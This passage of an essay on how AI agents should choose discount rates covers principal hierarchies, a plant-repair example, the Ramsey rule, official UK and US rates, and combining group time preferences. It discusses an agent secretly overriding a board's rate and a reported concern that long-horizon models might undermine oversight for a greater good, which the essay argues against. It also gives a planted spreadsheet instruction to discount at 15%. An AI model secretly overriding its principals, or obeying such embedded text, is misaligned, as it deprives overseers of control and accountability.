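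Other developers have similar arrangements. Anthropic names itself, operators and end users as the three kinds of principal for its Claude models. The January 2026 version of *Claude's constitution* lets an operator give different users authority over different matters, such as one user over a project's design and another over its resources. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put OpenAI's own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'.

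These rankings determine whose instruction prevails when two conflict, but they do not supply a discount rate. If no principal has mentioned time, the model relies on whatever disposition it acquired in training. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude is meant to weigh a user's long-term flourishing alongside their immediate interests, but that guidance concerns the welfare of the person in the conversation. It does not specify how the plant agent should value a loss ten years away.

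According to Hennis, Microsoft's draft requires autonomous work to have an agreed stopping condition, after which the model may not continue or restart without new authorization. This limits how long the agent works, but not how far into the future its decisions have effects. For example, an agent could sign a ten-year supply contract and still stop when required.

Under another clause of the draft, web pages, files, tool outputs and messages from other AI systems carry no authority by default. If the plant agent opens a supplier's spreadsheet containing the line "discount all savings at 15%", it should treat the line as information about the supplier and keep to the board's 5%.

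### A manager with a quarterly bonus

Suppose the board has adopted its ten-year plan and its 5% rate. The repair is worth making at that rate, so the agent schedules it for this quarter. The plant manager's bonus is 2% of the quarter's profit, so the 1 million repair would cost him 20,000, and he tells the agent to drop it. If the agent obeys and nobody revives the repair, the company gives up 228,000 in present value. (A later section looks at how often managers' incentives work this way.)

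On the procedural view, the manager has authority over many things at the plant, but he may not change the time frame because the board has settled it. The agent should keep the repair in the schedule, tell him why, and refer the matter to someone who can speak for the board. It should not order the parts while pretending to comply.

Whether a real agent would do this depends on where the board's plan is written down. If the company has put the plan into the operator's policy and the manager is an ordinary user, all three developers' rankings favour the board. But if the manager configures the agent himself, his instructions count as the operator's, because the definition that Hennis reports covers the organization and does not separate its board from its staff. The agent would see a legitimate policy of maximizing quarterly profit and might never see the board's minutes. It would then act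 against the people entitled to decide, even though it followed the ranking correctly. The developer cannot fix this from outside the company. The company has to state in the agent's mandate who may change the horizon, which a later section covers, and prevent the manager from editing that part.

He could also avoid mentioning the horizon and ask the agent only to put the repair off until next quarter. That sounds like ordinary scheduling and may well be within his authority. At 5%, delaying a payment of 1 million by three months saves the company about 12,000, as long as the repair still happens in time. But he can make the same request every quarter. An agent that judged each request separately would find each one reasonable, and the manager could in effect cancel the plan by postponing the repair until the loss occurred. To prevent this, the agent needs a latest date for the repair, set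 by the board, or a rule that refers repeated postponements to someone more senior.

The manager may sometimes be right. Perhaps the plant is short of cash this month, or he has learned that the machine will be obsolete in six years. Obsolescence would affect the benefits of the repair but not the company's time preference, so the agent should include it in its forecast and test the repair again at the board's rate of 5%. Given the manager's bonus, though, the agent should seek some evidence for his claim.

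### When those in authority are short-sighted

One objection to this view is that a board can be as short-sighted as a manager, because directors keep their seats only while shareholders vote for them. Ross quotes the Delaware judge Leo Strine, who thought it "jejune" to demand long-term management from boards when the stockholders who can replace them trade on short-term price movements. Directors had reason to fear being replaced when Ross wrote. Activist hedge funds, which buy a stake in a company and then press it to change course, ran 347 campaigns in 2014 and won 73% of their battles for board seats. Ross also cites a study of S&P 500 companies that found payouts to shareholders more than doubled as a share of cash flow between 2003 and 2013, while capital spending fell. Some boards may have made these changes to keep activists away.

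Those figures do not establish that the boards were wrong. A company with few good projects ought to return cash to its shareholders, and the study's totals do not separate such companies from those that underfunded good projects. But the objection still applies if only some boards are short-sighted. An agent that applies such a board's time preference will carry the error into every decision it makes, faster and more consistently than managers who might have been slow to comply. The same concern applies to ministers facing an election.

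Defenders of the procedural view argue that nobody could hold an agent to account if it corrected the board, for example by discounting at 3% when the board has said 12%. When a board chooses badly, shareholders can vote it out, and a court can at least ask whether it acted in good faith. If an agent substituted its own rate, the directors would be answering for a choice they did not make and might never discover. They would see only that the agent was approving more repairs than they expected, which an optimistic forecast could explain equally well.

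A comment in *Claude's new constitution*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports a related fear among some people who follow AI safety: that a model trained to have long-term goals of its own could more easily conclude that it should undermine human oversight for the greater good than a model that only follows the day's instructions. The comment offers no experiment to support this view. But the danger it describes grows with how much the agent cares about the distant future, so a more patient agent would have a stronger motive to override an impatient board.

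The reply is convincing against an agent that changes the rate in secret, but it gives no reason for the agent to keep quiet. The agent can tell the board that at a 12% discount rate it will turn down a repair that is worthwhile at any rate below 7.2%, and ask whether the directors intend this. The directors then decide knowing this consequence, and there is a record of what they knew.

Accountability is also weaker than the reply assumes when the horizon is long. Ross notes that shareholders find a board's decision especially hard to challenge when its effects are in the future and speculative. Paramount alleged that Time's directors wanted to keep themselves in office. The court found no such motive, but a plan whose benefits are due in ten years protects the directors who made it from being proved wrong for most of that time. Directors who choose a short horizon may leave before the unrepaired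 machine fails. In both cases, the shareholders who could have punished the mistake may have sold their shares by the time it becomes apparent. The people who live near the plant in year ten could never vote for its directors, and under the procedural view their interests count only as far as the board chooses or the law requires.

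## The view that the public, including future people, should set it

On this view, the agent's time preference should reflect the interests of everyone its decisions affect, including people not yet born. The agent would use a social discount rate, the rate used to compare gains and losses to the public at different dates. Defenders of this view mainly have public bodies in mind, though some would apply it to the harm that companies do to outsiders. Future people cannot choose the rate, so people alive today must choose it for them. Economists and philosophers have argued for a century about how to do so.

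### The Ramsey rule

Most of the argument uses a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who published the work behind it in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the social discount rate, δ (delta) is pure time preference, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how fast the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. If η is 1, someone who consumes twice as much as you gains half as much from an extra pound, and if η is 2, a quarter as much.

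The rule follows from comparing one extra pound now with one in year t. If consumption per person is c₀ now and c_t then, the later pound is worth

e^(−δt) × (c_t / c₀)^(−η)

times as much as the present one. When consumption grows at a steady rate g, this equals e^(−(δ + ηg)t), so the value of a later pound falls by δ + ηg a year. With growth of 2% and η at 1, people are twice as rich after 35 years and an extra pound does them half as much good, even if δ is zero.

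If future people are poorer than we are, g is negative and the rate can be negative too, which means a later benefit counts for more than the same benefit now. η applies between people alive today as well as between generations. Freeman and Groom, in their review for the British Treasury, recommend a value of 1.25 for both purposes, which gives an extra pound 2.4 times the weight when it goes to someone with half the income. Anyone who discounts benefits to our descendants because they will be richer ought, for consistency, to favour large transfers from rich to poor now.

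### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these numbers began with the Stern Review of 2006, a report on the economics of climate change by Nicholas Stern for the British government. CORE Econ explains that Stern discounted by 1.4% a year, 1.3% because people would be richer and 0.1% because humanity might not survive. (A risk of 0.1% a year comes to nearly 10% over a century.) The 0.1%, which usually appears as Stern's δ, is an allowance for this risk, and his pure time preference was zero.

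The American economist William Nordhaus objected that a rate as low as Stern's "magnifies impacts in the distant future". CORE Econ puts Nordhaus's rate at 4.3%, of which 3 points are impatience. Other accounts put it at about 5.5%. The Ramsey rule gives that figure with the values in the 2007 version of his climate model (δ of 1.5%, η of 2 and growth of about 2%). A loss of 1 million in 100 years is worth 249,000 today at Stern's rate, 14,800 at 4.3% and 4,700 at 5.5%. According to CORE Econ, Stern recommended a carbon price of $360 a ton for 2015, and Nordhaus recommended $35.

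On CORE Econ's figures, the disagreement between Nordhaus and Stern is about impatience, as people often describe it. On the 5.5% figures, impatience accounts for only about a third of the gap. If Nordhaus had cut δ from 1.5% to Stern's 0.1% and kept everything else, his rate would still have been 4.1% and the loss would have been worth about 18,000. The rest comes from g, which reflects how rich he expected later generations to be, and η, which reflects how much he thought that mattered.

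### Markets or ethics

Nordhaus based his discount rate on people's behaviour, using interest rates to show what they require in return for waiting. On this approach, which economists call descriptive, a government should not be more patient than its citizens. Stern's approach, which they call prescriptive, starts from what the present generation owes to later ones.

The descriptive side has one good argument that does not depend on anybody's impatience. Suppose it costs 100,000 now to prevent a loss of 1 million in 100 years. At a discount rate of 1.4%, this is worth doing. But 100,000 invested at 5.5% for a century grows to 21 million, and people then would presumably rather have the 21 million.

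That works only if somebody invests the money, leaves it alone for a hundred years and then gives it to the people who suffer the loss. A government that decides against prevention usually spends the money on something else or leaves it with taxpayers. Money also cannot make up for some losses, such as the extinction of a species. Freeman and Groom would account for scarce natural goods by raising their value in the forecast, by default as fast as incomes grow, rather than by lowering the discount rate.

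The prescriptive side points out that only living people trade in markets. Someone who would pay extra to take a holiday this year instead of next is giving up her own money for her own benefit. A government that uses her impatience to discount the damage from a flood in 2126 is weighing other people's losses against her gains, and her market choices don't justify that.

Anyone using the descriptive approach also has to choose which market to use. According to Freeman and Groom, inflation-linked British government bonds yielded 1.7% a year over ten years and 2.2% over thirty in June 2026, while investors in British shares expected about 5 percentage points more than a safe return. So the market rate could be 2% or 7%, depending on how much risk it includes. For a safe benefit, the two approaches currently agree quite well. Freeman and Groom get 1.875% from the Ramsey rule, and they think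 people overstate the divide. The gap was much wider a few years ago, when central banks were buying bonds and pushing yields down, so the agreement may not last.

### The case against pure time preference

*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* recounts that Ramsey himself thought discounting later well-being was "ethically indefensible". It also quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who held that when something happens is not in itself a reason to care more or less about it. An agent can keep its plans consistent with a δ of zero, since zero is also a constant rate.

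Rawls was writing there about the parts of one person's life. Applying his argument to future generations requires a further premise, that a government should be impartial between people. Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argued for this premise in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992) by comparing time with space. Nobody thinks an injury matters less the farther the victim is from the person who caused it, and Cowen and Parfit saw no reason to treat time differently. Small discount rates also have absurd results over long periods. For example, at 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

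Cowen and Parfit accepted that later benefits are often less certain, or go to richer people. They objected that a single yearly percentage hides these reasons and implies that they grow steadily over time, which they often don't. For example, a nuclear waste store does not become less likely to leak with each passing year.

In *Discounting the Future* (1994), the economist and philosopher John Broome distinguishes discounting goods from discounting well-being. Economists mostly discount goods, such as money or grain, and growing wealth may justify that. This does not imply that a year of someone's happiness is worth less in 2126. In the Ramsey rule, Broome's position allows a positive discount rate on goods (r) with the discount rate on well-being (δ) at zero.

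### The case for it

Some defenders of a positive δ appeal to special obligations. Most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and a generation might likewise owe more to the next one than to people ten generations later. A positive δ would then reflect the weakening of these ties over generations. Cowen and Parfit replied that such ties may justify favouring one's own when handing out benefits but do not make it acceptable to injure strangers. If they are right, a ministry's agent could discount the pleasure people will get from a park in 2126, but not the cancers caused by waste the ministry had buried.

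Another defence is that impartiality asks too much of people alive now, and this one can be put in numbers. Take a simple economy in which capital earns a fixed return r and nothing else causes growth. The Ramsey rule says that consumption should grow at (r − δ)/η a year. If people save a share s of their income, capital and consumption grow at s × r, so the best share to save is

s = (r − δ) / (ηr)

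In 2007 the economist Partha Dasgupta objected that the Stern Review's values, δ of 0.1% and η of 1, imply that people should save 97.5% of their income if the return is 4%. Raising δ to 1.5% lowers the figure to 62.5%, while raising η to 2 instead lowers it to 49%, so the objection counts more against Stern's η than his δ. Technical progress would lower all of these figures, since it makes later people richer without anyone's saving. Cowen and Parfit had a different answer, which was that if there is a limit to what one generation must give up, a government should say so instead of pretending that later people matter less.

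Democratic principles give a separate reason for a positive δ. Stephen Marglin argued in 1963 that a democratic government should reflect the preferences of people now living, and those people are impatient. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion among health economists from November 2026, Matthew Taylor similarly explains discounting as a result of people wanting good things sooner. But his colleague Hayden Holmes notes that many people would accept slightly worse health now in return for better health later in life, so their preferences don't supply one δ for everything. Voters' impatience about their own holidays is also poor evidence of how they want the government to treat their great-grandchildren, and Freeman and Groom found few good estimates of that preference.

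The case against discounting future well-being seems stronger where an agent would harm people who get nothing in return. For other decisions, a small discount rate (δ) is a tolerable compromise, but its exact size matters a lot over long periods. At 0.5% a year, the well-being of someone living in 100 years counts for about 61% as much as ours, compared with about 5% at 3% a year.

### What the experts recommend

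In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed more than 200 economists who had published on discounting. They asked each economist to recommend a long-term, risk-free social discount rate and to give a separate value for each part of the Ramsey rule.

| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended social discount rate | 2.27% | 2% |
| Pure time preference (δ) | 1.1% | 0.5% |
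| η | 1.35 | 1 |
| Growth (g) | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Recommended rates ranged from 0% to 10%, but more than three-quarters of the experts found 2% acceptable, and over 90% could accept some rate between 1% and 3%. The most common answer for δ was zero. With the experts' average inputs, the Ramsey rule gives about 3.4%, well above the 2.27% they recommended on average. Most of them were not simply applying the rule, and some considered other factors, such as uncertainty about growth.

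The survey makes 5.5% look high for a rate excluding risk, and suggests that economists can agree on a number while disagreeing about the reasons for it. But the respondents were experts, so their agreement doesn't amount to public consent. Freeman and Groom, who co-wrote the survey, later carried out the British review and again arrived at 2% excluding risk, so the two results are not fully independent.

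### How official rates move

In the United States, the president's Office of Management and Budget sets the discount rates for judging regulations. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the office proposed in April 2023 to replace the 3% and 7% rates in its 2003 guidance with 1.7%, its estimate of the average inflation-adjusted return on long-term government debt over thirty years, and settled on 2% that November. *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget*, from the free-market advocacy group CEI, objected that the rate was an ethical choice and that a number drawn out of a hat would be as defensible. That overstates the problem, because returns on government debt do provide some evidence, but the office did have to choose which market and which thirty years to use.

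The 2% rate lasted about fifteen months, until President Trump's Executive Order 14192 restored the 2003 guidance, as EDGI reports. The economist Joseph Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft for the office, still favours a revision, with caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

An agent could easily use the wrong US discount rate. *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility* (Webb, 2026), dated April 2026, gives 2% as current. A memo from OMB (2026) lists official rates for the year, but they are for decisions such as whether to lease or buy, and OMB says they do not apply to regulatory analysis. An agent drafting a federal regulation in late 2026 should check OMB's page for newer rates and, if there are none, start from 3% and 7%.

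Britain's rate has moved less often. Until 2003 the Treasury based it on what money would earn if left in the private sector, according to HM Treasury, and then it switched to a rate built on the Ramsey rule. That rate stayed at 3.5% until 2026. Freeman and Groom recommended 3%, made up as follows:

| Component | Old rate | 2026 recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
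| η | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth (g) | 2% | 1.5% |
| Adjustment for rare disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Rate before risk | 2.5% | 1.875%, rounded to 2% |
| Allowance for risk | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

The adjustment for disasters is negative because resources would be worth more to people made poor by a disaster. It accounts for almost all of the cut, since the changes to η and g nearly cancel. Pure time preference did not change, so the lower rate isn't evidence that Britain has decided to care more about its descendants.

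The Treasury announced the cut on September 7, 2026, and updated the Green Book on October 28. In a press release the following week, the University of York reported that ministers had accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and had promised to look at the rate again every five years.

Within days of the September announcement, an opposition member of parliament asked how the change affected the cost of Britain's 99-year agreement with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), that the payments were still worth £101 million a year in today's money. Only their present value had changed. As a rough illustration, a constant £101 million a year for 99 years is worth £2.8 billion today at a discount rate of 3.5% and £3.2 billion at 3%.

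Over a century the differences between official rates are as large as the difference between Stern and Nordhaus:

| Rate | Present value of 1 million lost in 100 years |
|---|---|
| United States, 2023 guidance: 2% | 138,000 |
| Britain, 2026 recommendation: 3%, falling to 2.25% | 78,000 |
| United States, 2003 guidance, consumption: 3% | 52,000 |
| Britain, old rate: 3.5%, falling to 2.5% | 51,000 |
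| United States, 2003 guidance, investment: 7% | 1,150 |

(The British rates fall for later years, for reasons that belong with the combining of different people's time preferences.)

### An agent that drafts policy

British departments have little choice about the discount rate, because HM Treasury says the Green Book is mandatory for proposals that involve significant public spending. An agent drafting such a proposal is doing the department's work, so the same requirement applies to it.

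Freeman and Groom recommend that public bodies should not have discount rates of their own, except where projects differ in risk or length. Separate rates can lead a government to fund the worse of two projects even when each agent calculates correctly. Suppose the health ministry's agent discounts at 1% and the transport ministry's at 3%, and each is considering a project that costs 1 million and pays off in thirty years. The health project returns 1.4 million and passes, while the transport project returns 2.4 million and narrowly fails.

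The objection is that people now in power choose the official rate, and the people it affects most cannot complain. An agent with good reason to think δ should be zero would share in the mistake by using 0.5%. But an agent that quietly used its own figure would replace the public's judgement with its own, and the next agent might prefer 7%. The agent can still help future people without changing the rate. For projects that span generations, Freeman and Groom want appraisals to show undiscounted benefits year by year, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately. The Green Book only guides advice to ministers, who can still approve a project that fails at 3% if they think later generations deserve it.

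Now suppose a new government changes the discount rate after an American agency's AI agent has drafted a rule that costs 1 million now and prevents a loss of 2.5 million in thirty years. At the old rate of 2%, preventing the loss is worth 1.38 million today, so the rule passes. The restored guidance uses both 3% and 7%. The rule still passes at 3%, where the benefit is worth 1.03 million, but fails at 7%, where it is worth 0.33 million. An official then has to decide which result matters more.

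The agent should use the new rate from the day it takes effect, leave finished appraisals as they are, and tell officials which pending decisions the change reverses. For a project already under way, the agent should compare the benefits with the money not yet spent. If the agency had already spent 600,000 of the 1 million, finishing would still be worthwhile at 3% but not at 7%. In Britain, the Green Book rate was still 3.5% between September 7 and October 28, although the change to 3% had been announced. An agent writing an appraisal then would have done best to use 3.5%, the rate in force, and mention whether 3% changed the answer.

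The agent also needs to know why the rate changed. If a government lowers the rate because it expects slower growth, the agent should use the same slower growth in its forecasts of benefits. Freeman and Groom found that some departments' forecasts did not match the growth assumed in the old rate.

Even if projects lasting decades can't be rethought after every election, that gives an agent no authority to keep the rate under which the work began once a government has lawfully changed it. Governments do have a reason to leave the rate alone. Webb's paper shows that a fixed schedule of rates keeps comparisons between periods consistent when the people in charge keep changing. At 3.5%, a steady benefit over the next ten years weighs slightly more than an equal yearly benefit over the fifteen years after that, while at 3% it weighs less. A minister who cares about railways and a successor who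 cares about hospitals will rank those two periods the same way as long as both keep the schedule. A government that wants to bind its successors can sign contracts or pass laws.

### A company's agent and harm to outsiders

Suppose a company's plant will leak solvent into the groundwater and do 1 million of damage to its neighbours in fifty years. Prevention costs 100,000 now. At the 5% discount rate the board uses for the company's own projects, the damage is worth 87,000 today, which is less than prevention costs. At a social rate of 3% it is worth 228,000, so the company should prevent it. But the damage falls on other people, so an agent that maximizes the company's profit would ignore it whatever the discount rate, unless the law or the board made it count.

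People who would leave this to the law argue that a company has no mandate to decide what its owners should give up for strangers. If one firm's agent takes account of harms that its rivals ignore, the firm may lose business to them and the harm will happen anyway. A government can price the harm for every firm at once, using the public's discount rate, and it can forbid the worst harms without discounting them at all. If a tax already covers the damage, an agent that also counted that damage at a social rate would charge the company for it twice.

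How well this works depends on when the company has to pay. A charge of 228,000 today is calculated at the public's rate, so the agent will choose prevention whatever rate its board prefers. If the law instead makes the company liable for the full 1 million when the damage appears, the company's own time preference affects the decision again. The agent discounts that bill at 5%, gets 87,000 and lets the solvent leak. The company may also no longer exist when the bill is due.

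Laws, however, lag behind what companies know and often don't cover harm done abroad. A company can lobby to weaken them, and people not yet born can't sue or lobby for better ones. An agent makes this problem more serious, because a program that searches thousands of options for the cheapest legal one will tend to find those that cause harm the company doesn't have to pay for. British directors must already consider their company's impact on the community and the environment, so a board could reasonably tell its agent to count such harms at a social rate.

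The agent should obey the law even when breaking it would be cheaper. If the law doesn't address a serious harm, the agent can value the harm at the official social rate, show the board that figure (228,000) and the cost of prevention (100,000), and ask the board to decide. It should not make the decision itself by applying the company's own rate to other people's losses.

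## The view that it should combine the time preferences of everyone the agent serves

On this view, an agent that works for several people should give some weight to each person's time preference. A family firm might have one partner who needs cash this year and another who is thinking of her grandchildren, and its agent would compromise between them. Combining time preferences seems fair, but it can make the agent keep changing its plans, even when each person's preference is perfectly steady.

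If the partners can borrow and lend freely at one market interest rate, the agent can use that rate and doesn't need to combine their time preferences. The problem of how to combine them arises when the partners can't borrow and lend this way, or when a decision affects all of them at the same moment, as a safer plant or a new park does.

### Ten now or fifteen tomorrow

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe two people, Constantine and Patience, who share whatever they get and choose the option with the higher total utility. Constantine's discount factor is 0.5 a day and Patience's is 0.8. They can each have 10 units of utility on one day or 15 on the day after:

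| | 10 on the earlier day | 15 on the later day |
|---|---|---|
| **Today or tomorrow** | | |
| Constantine | 10 | 7.5 |
| Patience | 10 | 12 |
| Together | 20 | 19.5 |
| **Tomorrow or the day after** | | |
| Constantine | 5 | 3.75 |
| Patience | 8 | 9.6 |
| Together | 13 | 13.35 |

Together they take the 10 when it is available today, but prefer to wait for the 15 when both options are a day further off. So on Monday they would plan to wait for the 15, but on Tuesday they would take the 10.

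Constantine always wants the 10 and Patience always wants the 15. But each day of delay reduces Constantine's stake by half and Patience's by only a fifth, so the combined preference follows his for choices about today and hers for choices about later.

This is present bias. Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum of utilities produces it when the members value outcomes the same way but discount them differently. An agent that maximized two such partners' combined welfare would therefore be present-biased even if neither partner was.

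### Why an average discount factor doesn't solve it

An obvious remedy is to give the agent one discount factor between the two, such as 0.65. The agent would then be consistent, but it would sometimes act against the wishes of both people. Suppose it could change their plans by adding 42 units of utility today, taking away 130 tomorrow and adding 100 the day after:

| | Discount factor | Value of the change |
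|---|---|---|
| Constantine | 0.5 | 42 − 65 + 25 = 2 |
| Patience | 0.8 | 42 − 104 + 64 = 2 |
| The agent | 0.65 | 42 − 84.5 + 42.25 = −0.25 |

Both people want the change, but the agent refuses it. Constantine barely minds tomorrow's loss because it doesn't come today. Patience minds it a good deal, but she gives nearly as much weight to the gain that follows. The agent's discount factor is high enough to give the loss significant weight, but too low for the later gain to make up for it.

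Jackson and Yariv's main theorem generalizes this. Suppose a group's members have different discount factors, and the group ranks plans by a smooth collective utility function. If the ranking respects unanimity (when everyone prefers one plan, so does the group) and is consistent over time, it must use a single member's discount factor. If no two members share a discount factor, the group's ranking must match that member's ranking entirely. The theorem covers smooth rules that penalize inequality as well as those that add up utilities.

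The problem arises only when a choice has effects on at least three dates. Jackson and Yariv note that with only two dates, an average discount factor respects unanimity. An agent can therefore safely use the average to judge a repair that costs money on one date and saves money on another, but not a nuclear power station, which costs money to build, earns money for decades and then costs money to dismantle.

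### Three directors and three plans

Majority voting fails in a different way. Suppose three directors choose between three spending plans, each covering three years. The first director cares only about year one, the second has a discount factor of 0.5, and the third doesn't discount at all. With one set of numbers for Jackson and Yariv's example, the plans are worth the following:

| Plan | Benefits in years 1, 2 and 3 | First director | Second director | Third director |
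|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

The first and third directors vote for B over A. The first and second vote for C over B. Then the second and third vote for A over C, which returns the board to A. An agent that followed a series of such votes would adopt whichever plan the board happened to consider last.

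Jackson and Yariv prove that cycles like this occur whenever no majority shares a discount factor, unless something restricts the choice of plans. They also show that cycles don't occur if any two plans differ only by moving benefits in one direction, earlier or later. The plant repair from earlier sections meets this condition. It returns about 7.2% a year, so directors with discount rates below that vote for it, the others vote against, and the director with the middle rate decides. A board can therefore vote on repairs one at a time without cycles, but its votes on whole budgets may cycle.

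### Sixty planners in a laboratory

Jackson and Yariv also tested how people choose on behalf of others. They asked each of 60 people at a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, to choose payoffs for groups of three. They assigned each member's discount factor, so they knew what each payoff was worth to each member.

In one pair of choices, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third got the same amount either way. A payment of 105 in the first period was worth 105 to each of the two, while 160 in the second period was worth 32 to one and 144 to the other. The researchers then delayed both payments by one period. The earlier payment was now worth 21 to the less patient member and 95 to the more patient one, and the later payment was worth 6 and 130. More than a third of the planners chose the earlier payment in the original choice and the later payment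 in the delayed one.

Across all such pairs, 75% of the planners were present-biased and only one was consistent. Random choice would almost never produce so much present bias. But nobody in the experiment waited for anything, because the planners compared present values on a screen and made each choice once.

### Letting the weights change

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion that a group must choose between inconsistency and a dictator. They point out that the theorem assumes time invariance, which means that the group applies the same rule for weighing future dates afresh at every date. Constantine and Patience, for example, would have equal weights on Monday and equal weights again on Tuesday. This assumption is easy to miss because time invariance and time consistency amount to the same thing for one person with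 a constant discount factor. A mixed group can have either property but not both. Pakhnin (2023), in *Collective choice with heterogeneous time preferences*, a survey of this research, recommends making the difference harder to overlook by describing a decision-maker with a sequence of utility functions, one for each date.

Consistency returns if the agent multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor every period. After t periods, person i has the weight

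w_i × δ_i^t

where w_i is the starting weight and δ_i is the discount factor. (Dividing by the total turns the weights into shares.) On Tuesday, Constantine's weight is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. Taking the 10 is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 13, and waiting for the 15 is worth 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.8 × 12 = 13.35. These are the totals they calculated on Monday, so they wait as planned.

The price is that Constantine soon has hardly any say:

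| Periods since the start | Constantine's share of the weight | Patience's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 38% | 62% |
| 2 | 28% | 72% |
| 5 | 9% | 91% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% |

With more ordinary time preferences, the more patient partner's share of the combined weight grows more slowly. If two partners start with equal weight and discount at 1% and 7% a year, the patient one has 91% of the weight after forty years.

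Millner and Heal also object that the laboratory study had people make all their choices on a single date. It tested whether their ranking of two payments changed when both payments were moved further into the future. A test of consistency would have let the first period pass and then asked the planners whether they still wanted the rest of their plan. The criticism seems right. The 75% figure is good evidence that people choosing for a mixed group are more patient about distant dates than near ones, but it isn't evidence about whether they would later change their plans.

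Millner and Heal discuss some evidence about real groups, from 2014 research by Abi Adams and three colleagues on what households buy over time. A model with one shared discount factor and fixed weights fitted the data badly, while one in which the members' weights change as Millner and Heal describe fitted much better.

### The twins' inheritance

Whether it is fair for the impatient member to lose influence depends on what has happened in the meantime. In Millner and Heal's example, Ada and Bertha are identical twins, single and childless, with the same wealth. On their 60th birthday they inherit a fortune from a cousin they never met. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A planner gives each of them half and leaves.

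When the planner comes back ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved most of hers. A planner who gave the two women, now 70, equal weights again would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share and Bertha was counting on enjoying hers later.

If the weights change over time, the planner leaves Bertha's money alone. Millner and Heal show that shrinking weights are equivalent to fixed weights on each twin's utility over the whole period since the inheritance. On that reading, Ada hasn't lost anything, because she took her benefits early.

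In *Discounting under Disagreement*, Heal and Millner (2013) give another reason to keep to the original plan. Suppose the plan was efficient, so that nobody could have done better without someone else doing worse. Then no later change can benefit everyone, because any such change would have been available at the start. Someone will therefore always be entitled to object that a change breaks a promise. An agent for a fixed group of partners could follow the rule of departing from the plan only if every partner agrees.

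The twins are a favourable case, though, because Ada did spend the money. Under the formula, a person's weight depends on how much time has passed, not on what they have received. If a partnership earned nothing for its first ten years, the impatient partner would still lose influence despite having received nothing.

Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, consider an extreme case in which one person is patient and another cares only about today. The second person has no weight from the second day on, so a planner who kept to the original plan would never give him anything again, even though he would still want things as much as he did on the first day. Hayashi and Lombardi doubt that any planner could keep to such a plan.

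### Why a group's rate falls with distance

A mixed group also discounts the distant future at a lower rate than the near future. Suppose two owners with equal weight discount at 1% and 7%. To combine their views, the agent should average what a future sum is worth to each of them, and then work out which single rate would give that average. With continuous compounding, a sum of 1 million is worth the following today:

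| Years until the sum arrives | To the 1% owner | To the 7% owner | Average | Equivalent single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990,000 | 932,000 | 961,000 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 905,000 | 497,000 | 701,000 | 3.6% |
| 30 | 741,000 | 122,000 | 432,000 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 368,000 | 900 | 184,000 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 135,000 | 1 | 68,000 | 1.3% |

If the sum is due in 100 years, it is worth almost nothing today to the impatient owner, so nearly all of the average value comes from the patient one. As the delay grows, the equivalent rate falls towards 1% without reaching it. An agent that instead averaged the two rates and discounted at 4% would value the sum due in 100 years at 18,000, a tenth of the right figure.

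The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar result in 1998, starting from uncertainty. As Heal and Millner summarize it, someone unsure of the right discount rate should use a rate that approaches the lowest possible one for the far future. If an agent thinks 1% and 7% are equally likely to be right, its calculation is the one in the table. Such uncertainty is the usual reason for letting Britain's official rate fall for later years. Uncertainty differs from disagreement in that an agent may later learn that 7% was right and so have a good reason to change its plans, whereas two owners who disagree may never agree.

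Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, found that the rate of time preference falls over time in groups that can divide their income between members. An efficient plan gives impatient members more of the income early and patient members more of it later. Moving income from year 1 to year 2 therefore mostly affects impatient members, while moving it from year 50 to year 51 mostly affects patient ones. At each date, the group's rate is an average of its members' rates, weighted towards members who tolerate larger swings in their consumption. The group's rate falls over time if people tolerate such swings better as they get richer, which economists usually assume.

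In one of their examples, the members discount at 5% and 20% and don't much mind swings in consumption. The group's discount rate stays close to 20% for several years, drops steeply around year nine and settles near 5%. An agent working for this group would require a very high annual return from a project that paid off in five years, but would apply a much lower discount rate to the later years of one that paid off in thirty.

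Heal and Millner studied groups that live off a shared stock, such as a fishery or a company's capital, and decide how fast to use it. Here too the group's rate of pure time preference approaches that of its most patient member, who eventually receives all the consumption. For some spreads of opinion there is an exact formula. If members' rates follow a gamma distribution (a common bell-like curve that excludes negative values) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a member's utility, the group's rate at time t is

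μ / (1 + σ²t/μ)

If the members' discount rates have a mean and a standard deviation of 2%, the combined rate starts at 2% and falls to 1% after fifty years. The more the members disagree, the faster it falls.

These results apply to a plan that the group makes once and keeps. If the agent restarts the schedule every year, distant dates become near ones and get higher rates, and the reversals return. The agent can prevent this by attaching each rate to a calendar year instead of a length of delay, so that the rate for the year 2100 is the same whether the agent calculates it in 2026 or in 2076. This is Millner and Heal's solution in another form, and it has the same drawback.

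### Using one member's rate

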